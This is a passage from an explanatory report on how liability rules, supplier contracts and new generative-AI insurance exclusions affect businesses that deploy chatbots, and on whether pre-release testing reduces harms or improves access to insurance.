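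The contract does not protect the agency's business either. Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking its usage policy, and it accepts no liability for profits the customer loses as a result. A company in FoloToy's position would therefore have little chance of recovering lost sales from its supplier.

### Insurers' new exclusions

The agency may also have insurance. Many businesses buy commercial general liability policies, which pay when the business injures someone, damages property or commits certain other wrongs, such as defamation. Older policies often don't mention AI and may cover claims involving it because nothing excludes them, as the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin explains in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

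Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released three exclusions for generative AI, effective January 2026. Insurers can choose whether to add them. Verisk says they are meant to let insurers "generally exclude this emerging exposure", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big "I", an association of insurance agents.

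The exclusions are short. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), for example, removes cover for "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI, which it defines as a machine-based system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text or images. That clearly includes the agency's chatbot, but probably not one that only gives scripted replies.

| Loss from the agency's chatbot | Kind of insurance that might otherwise pay | Exclusion that could remove it |
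|---|---|---|
| Customer suffers a blood clot after bad advice | General liability, for bodily injury | CG 40 47 |
| Chatbot falsely calls a tour operator a fraud | General liability, for personal and advertising injury | CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 |
| Customer overpays because of a false refund rule | Errors and omissions, for mistakes in professional services | The insurer Berkley's "absolute" AI exclusion |

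The third standard form, the Insurance Services Office's CG 35 08, excludes bodily injury and property damage from separate cover for products and completed work.

An exclusion for losses "arising out of" AI can apply more widely than a customer might expect. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, an insurance broker's guide, warns that the broadest form may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor in a loss. Suppose an employee uses a chatbot to draft safety advice for a hiking tour, edits the draft and approves it, and a hiker gets hurt because a warning was missing. The employee's review may have made the advice safer, but the insurer could still refuse to pay.

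Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. Berkley's applies to policies for directors' and officers' liability, errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability. Its definition of AI, quoted by Jones Day (2026), includes systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, so the exclusion would apply to a program that ranks job applicants as well as to a chatbot. According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion also applies to claims over a company's policies and procedures for AI, so a company accused of testing its chatbot carelessly might not be insured against that claim either.

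It is unclear how many policies now contain such wording. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard exclusions at Verisk, did not know in July 2026 how many insurers were adopting them. McMullin had seen more insurers file with state regulators for permission to use them, and she expected rapid adoption. She also thought some insurers would hesitate because broad exclusions make a policy harder to sell, and no leading court case had yet tested the wording. The law firm Haynes Boone advises customers to negotiate, and cites a policy that excluded any claim "in any way involving" the customer's use of generative AI.

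If the agency's policy covers the injury up to $1 million and the agency recovers the full $50,000 from the developer, the agency still has to pay $950,000. If the exclusion applies, it has to pay $1.95 million.

### Could testing make insurance easier to get?

McMullin expects some insurers to cover AI risks for an extra premium instead of excluding them. Those insurers would have good reason to ask for test results. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim each year and the other half have a 3% chance. The expected annual cost of claims is $10,000 for a safer customer and $30,000 for a riskier one. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it would have to charge everyone about $20,000 plus its own costs, and some of the safer customers would leave. Test results could help the insurer identify the safer customers and charge them less.

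Test results would help an insurer judge the risk only if the tests resembled real use. Even then, the insurer couldn't tell a 1% risk from a 3% one from a clean result on a few hundred questions, because the risk also depends on how many people use the chatbot and how badly a mistake could injure them. The insurer would probably give as much weight to simpler facts, such as whether the chatbot can issue refunds or answers medical questions.

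Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and improve its access to insurance. We can reasonably expect something similar for AI, but nuclear operators are few, closely regulated and used to inspections, while a travel agency may have one employee who looks after the chatbot part-time. The agency should also describe its testing accurately, because an insurer may be able to refuse a claim if the agency said it tests every new version and then didn't.

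### Does this kind of assessment protect anyone else?

A company that chooses its tests to avoid lawsuits will focus mainly on people who can sue. It may neglect harm that nobody can trace to the chatbot, or that is too small to sue over.

Moffatt discovered the chatbot's mistake when Air Canada refused a refund the chatbot had promised. If the chatbot had wrongly said that no bereavement fare existed, Moffatt might have paid full price without ever learning of the error. An airline that wanted only to avoid claims would test for promises it can't keep, but would have little reason to test for wrongly denied refunds, which save it money.

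Suppose one chatbot fault causes a single $100,000 injury a year, and the victim has an 80% chance of winning compensation. Another fault costs 20,000 passengers $20 each, and one in 1,000 of them claims the money back.

| | Total harm | Compensation the airline expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| One serious injury | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| 20,000 small losses | $400,000 | $400 |

The small losses cause four times as much financial harm but cost the airline only 0.5% as much. An assessment that ranks risks by expected compensation would put them near the bottom.

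Organisations can also complete safety paperwork instead of looking for dangers. Kierans and colleagues describe research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance while people overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge". A deployer worried about what a claimant might find in its files could similarly test only the questions it expects its chatbot to pass.

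Supporters of liability can answer that the airline would have even less reason to prevent the injury without it. In the example, liability gives the airline an incentive of up to $80,000 to prevent an injury that it might otherwise leave to the passenger. Regulators and associations can also act when no individual would bother to sue, and they can combine losses that are small for each victim. A consumer association brought the case against Aesthetify without having to wait for a patient to be hurt, and the Federal Trade Commission acted against Rite Aid on behalf of thousands of shoppers.

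Some losses stay with customers by design. The EU's product liability rules do not cover purely financial losses. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the bank JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give their login details to an AI agent would bear any resulting losses. A company that sells such an agent therefore has less reason to prevent those losses than to prevent an injury.

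The criticism is therefore a good reason to involve more than lawyers in choosing the tests, but it does little to justify weakening liability. An airline can correct for much of the bias if it ranks risks by the total harm to other people, whoever ends up paying. It could then test whether the chatbot wrongly denies refunds as often as it wrongly promises them. IMDA's method allows this because it keeps any risk that could affect people's safety or prospects, whether or not it could lead to a lawsuit.

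### Do assessed systems cause fewer incidents?

Testing finds faults, and a fault that a company fixes before release cannot hurt a customer. It is much harder to show that companies that assess their systems have fewer incidents overall than companies that don't, and none of the studies described so far compared the two.

A convincing study of whether testing prevents serious incidents would need many companies. If 2% of untested chatbots caused a serious incident each year and testing halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 chatbots in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Companies also choose whether to test, which could bias the comparison. Careful companies probably test more and supervise their chatbots better, which would make testing look more effective than it is. But companies with dangerous applications may test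 more too, and companies that monitor their chatbots closely will notice more incidents, so testing could also look less effective than it is.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by randomly choosing which companies receive free testing before launch, then applying the same definition of an incident to all of them for a year. Leaving a medical chatbot untested would be hard to justify. For ordinary customer-service chatbots, researchers could compare a basic test with a thorough one and have people check a random sample of live conversations from both groups for wrong answers. A few hundred companies might be enough to show whether the extra testing reduces wrong answers, which are far more common than serious incidents.
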